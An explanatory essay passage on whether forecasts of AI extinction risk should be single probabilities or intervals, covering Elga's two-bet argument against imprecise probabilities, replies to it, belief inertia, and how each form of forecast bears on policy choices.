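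A single outcome can show that a range of dates was wrong, but not that an interval of probabilities was. If a forecaster says "2027 to 2038" and the event happens in 2045, her range missed. If she says "5% to 50%", her interval is compatible with the event either happening or not. We could test such intervals only by collecting many of them and checking whether between 5% and 50% of the events happened, which we can't do for extinction.

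### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have such an interval, because it gives her no sensible way to choose. He imagines offering her two bets on some claim H, one straight after the other. She knows that both are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H in between. The last two columns show her average result at each end of an interval of 10% to 80%:

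| | H is true | H is false | Average if H is 10% likely | Average if H is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | loses $10 | wins $15 | gains $12.50 | loses $5 |
| Bet B | wins $15 | loses $10 | loses $7.50 | gains $10 |
| Both | gains $5 | gains $5 | gains $5 | gains $5 |

Someone with a single probability always accepts at least one bet, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. But for someone with the interval, each bet is attractive at some probabilities in it and unattractive at others. If she can rationally accept or refuse a bet in such cases, she may refuse A and then B, and end up with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational.

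A government could make the same mistake. It might reject a programme that would be worthwhile if AI is dangerous, because the danger may be small, and then reject another that would be worthwhile if AI is safe, because the danger may be large. Adopting both would have left it better off whether AI is dangerous or safe.

Elga considers several ways to defend the interval. The person could bet according to its midpoint, 45%. But then she must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the exact probability she wanted to avoid. Her interval could instead narrow to fit her choices, so that refusing A leaves it at 60% to 80% and she then accepts B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make her more confident of rain. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga replies that once she has refused A, B offers the same gains and losses as it would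 if A had never been offered, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

Several philosophers answer that the person can avoid the trap by choosing the option whose worst average result across the interval is best. After accepting A, she would accept B as well, since a certain $5 is better than risking an average loss of $5. After refusing A, she would refuse B, because its worst average is a loss of $7.50. She can work this out beforehand, so when she considers A she is choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not defeat this rule, but points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

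Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with interval probabilities can look ahead in this way. Someone offered a 45-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day may accept or refuse on a whim. That wavering is why we said she had no exact probability, but it also means she can't predict what she will do about bet B. Mahtani thinks that making plans may still offer a way out, if its supporters can answer Elga's objection. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

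The dispute remains open. Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number to choose. He explicitly allows that two rational people with the same evidence might assign different exact probabilities. An expert who follows him can say 10% without implying that a colleague who says 2% has made a mistake.

### "10%", "5 to 50%" or "we cannot say"

Experts who agree with Alexander or Elga would give a single probability, and could say how much it might change with more thought. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would give an interval. Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing numbers, but want each one to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether it justifies any action. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely combine researchers' answers.

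The three statements also differ in how much they help someone decide. Imagine one measure that is worth taking if the risk is above 2%, and a costlier one that is worth taking only above 20%:

| Statement | Measure worth taking above 2% | Measure worth taking above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| "10%" | take it | don't take it |
| "5 to 50%" | take it | no answer |
| "We cannot say" | no answer | no answer |

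A forecaster who gives an event with no track record a 10% probability isn't necessarily overconfident, even though the exact figure sounds confident. She may think that an hour's conversation could move her estimate to 2% or 30%, and if she says so, she has claimed very little. She is overconfident if she thinks the evidence requires 10%, or that further argument would barely change her estimate.

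Taken literally, "5 to 50%" is a bolder claim than "10%, but I'm very unsure", although it sounds more modest. It implies that no reasonable estimate is below 5%, yet the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament both gave lower figures. An expert who says "10%, but I'm very unsure" doesn't have to argue that those figures are unreasonable, but one who chooses the interval does. If she only means that her own estimate would probably stay between 5% and 50% after more thought, she should say so, because that claim is weaker and she could partly test it.

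"We cannot say" claims almost nothing if it means only that the speaker has no estimate. But "nobody can say" is also a claim about everyone else's evidence, and needs an argument like Narayanan and Kapoor's. Declining to narrow the range of probabilities at all can also prevent someone from learning. Suppose evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone whose interval was 5% to 50% should move to about 34% to 91%. If her interval contained every probability between 0% and 100%, it would still do so afterwards, because some of those probabilities are so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence hardly moves them. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* reports that Roger White and Aron Vallinder have raised it as an objection. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*,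 replies that many narrower sets of probabilities don't have the problem.

Someone who says "we cannot say" how likely an event is, and then treats the risk as negligible, is acting as if he had a very low estimate, without having to defend it. Someone who says the same thing and then demands an emergency ban is also acting on an unstated estimate, but a high one. If they stated their numbers, other people could at least ask where they came from.
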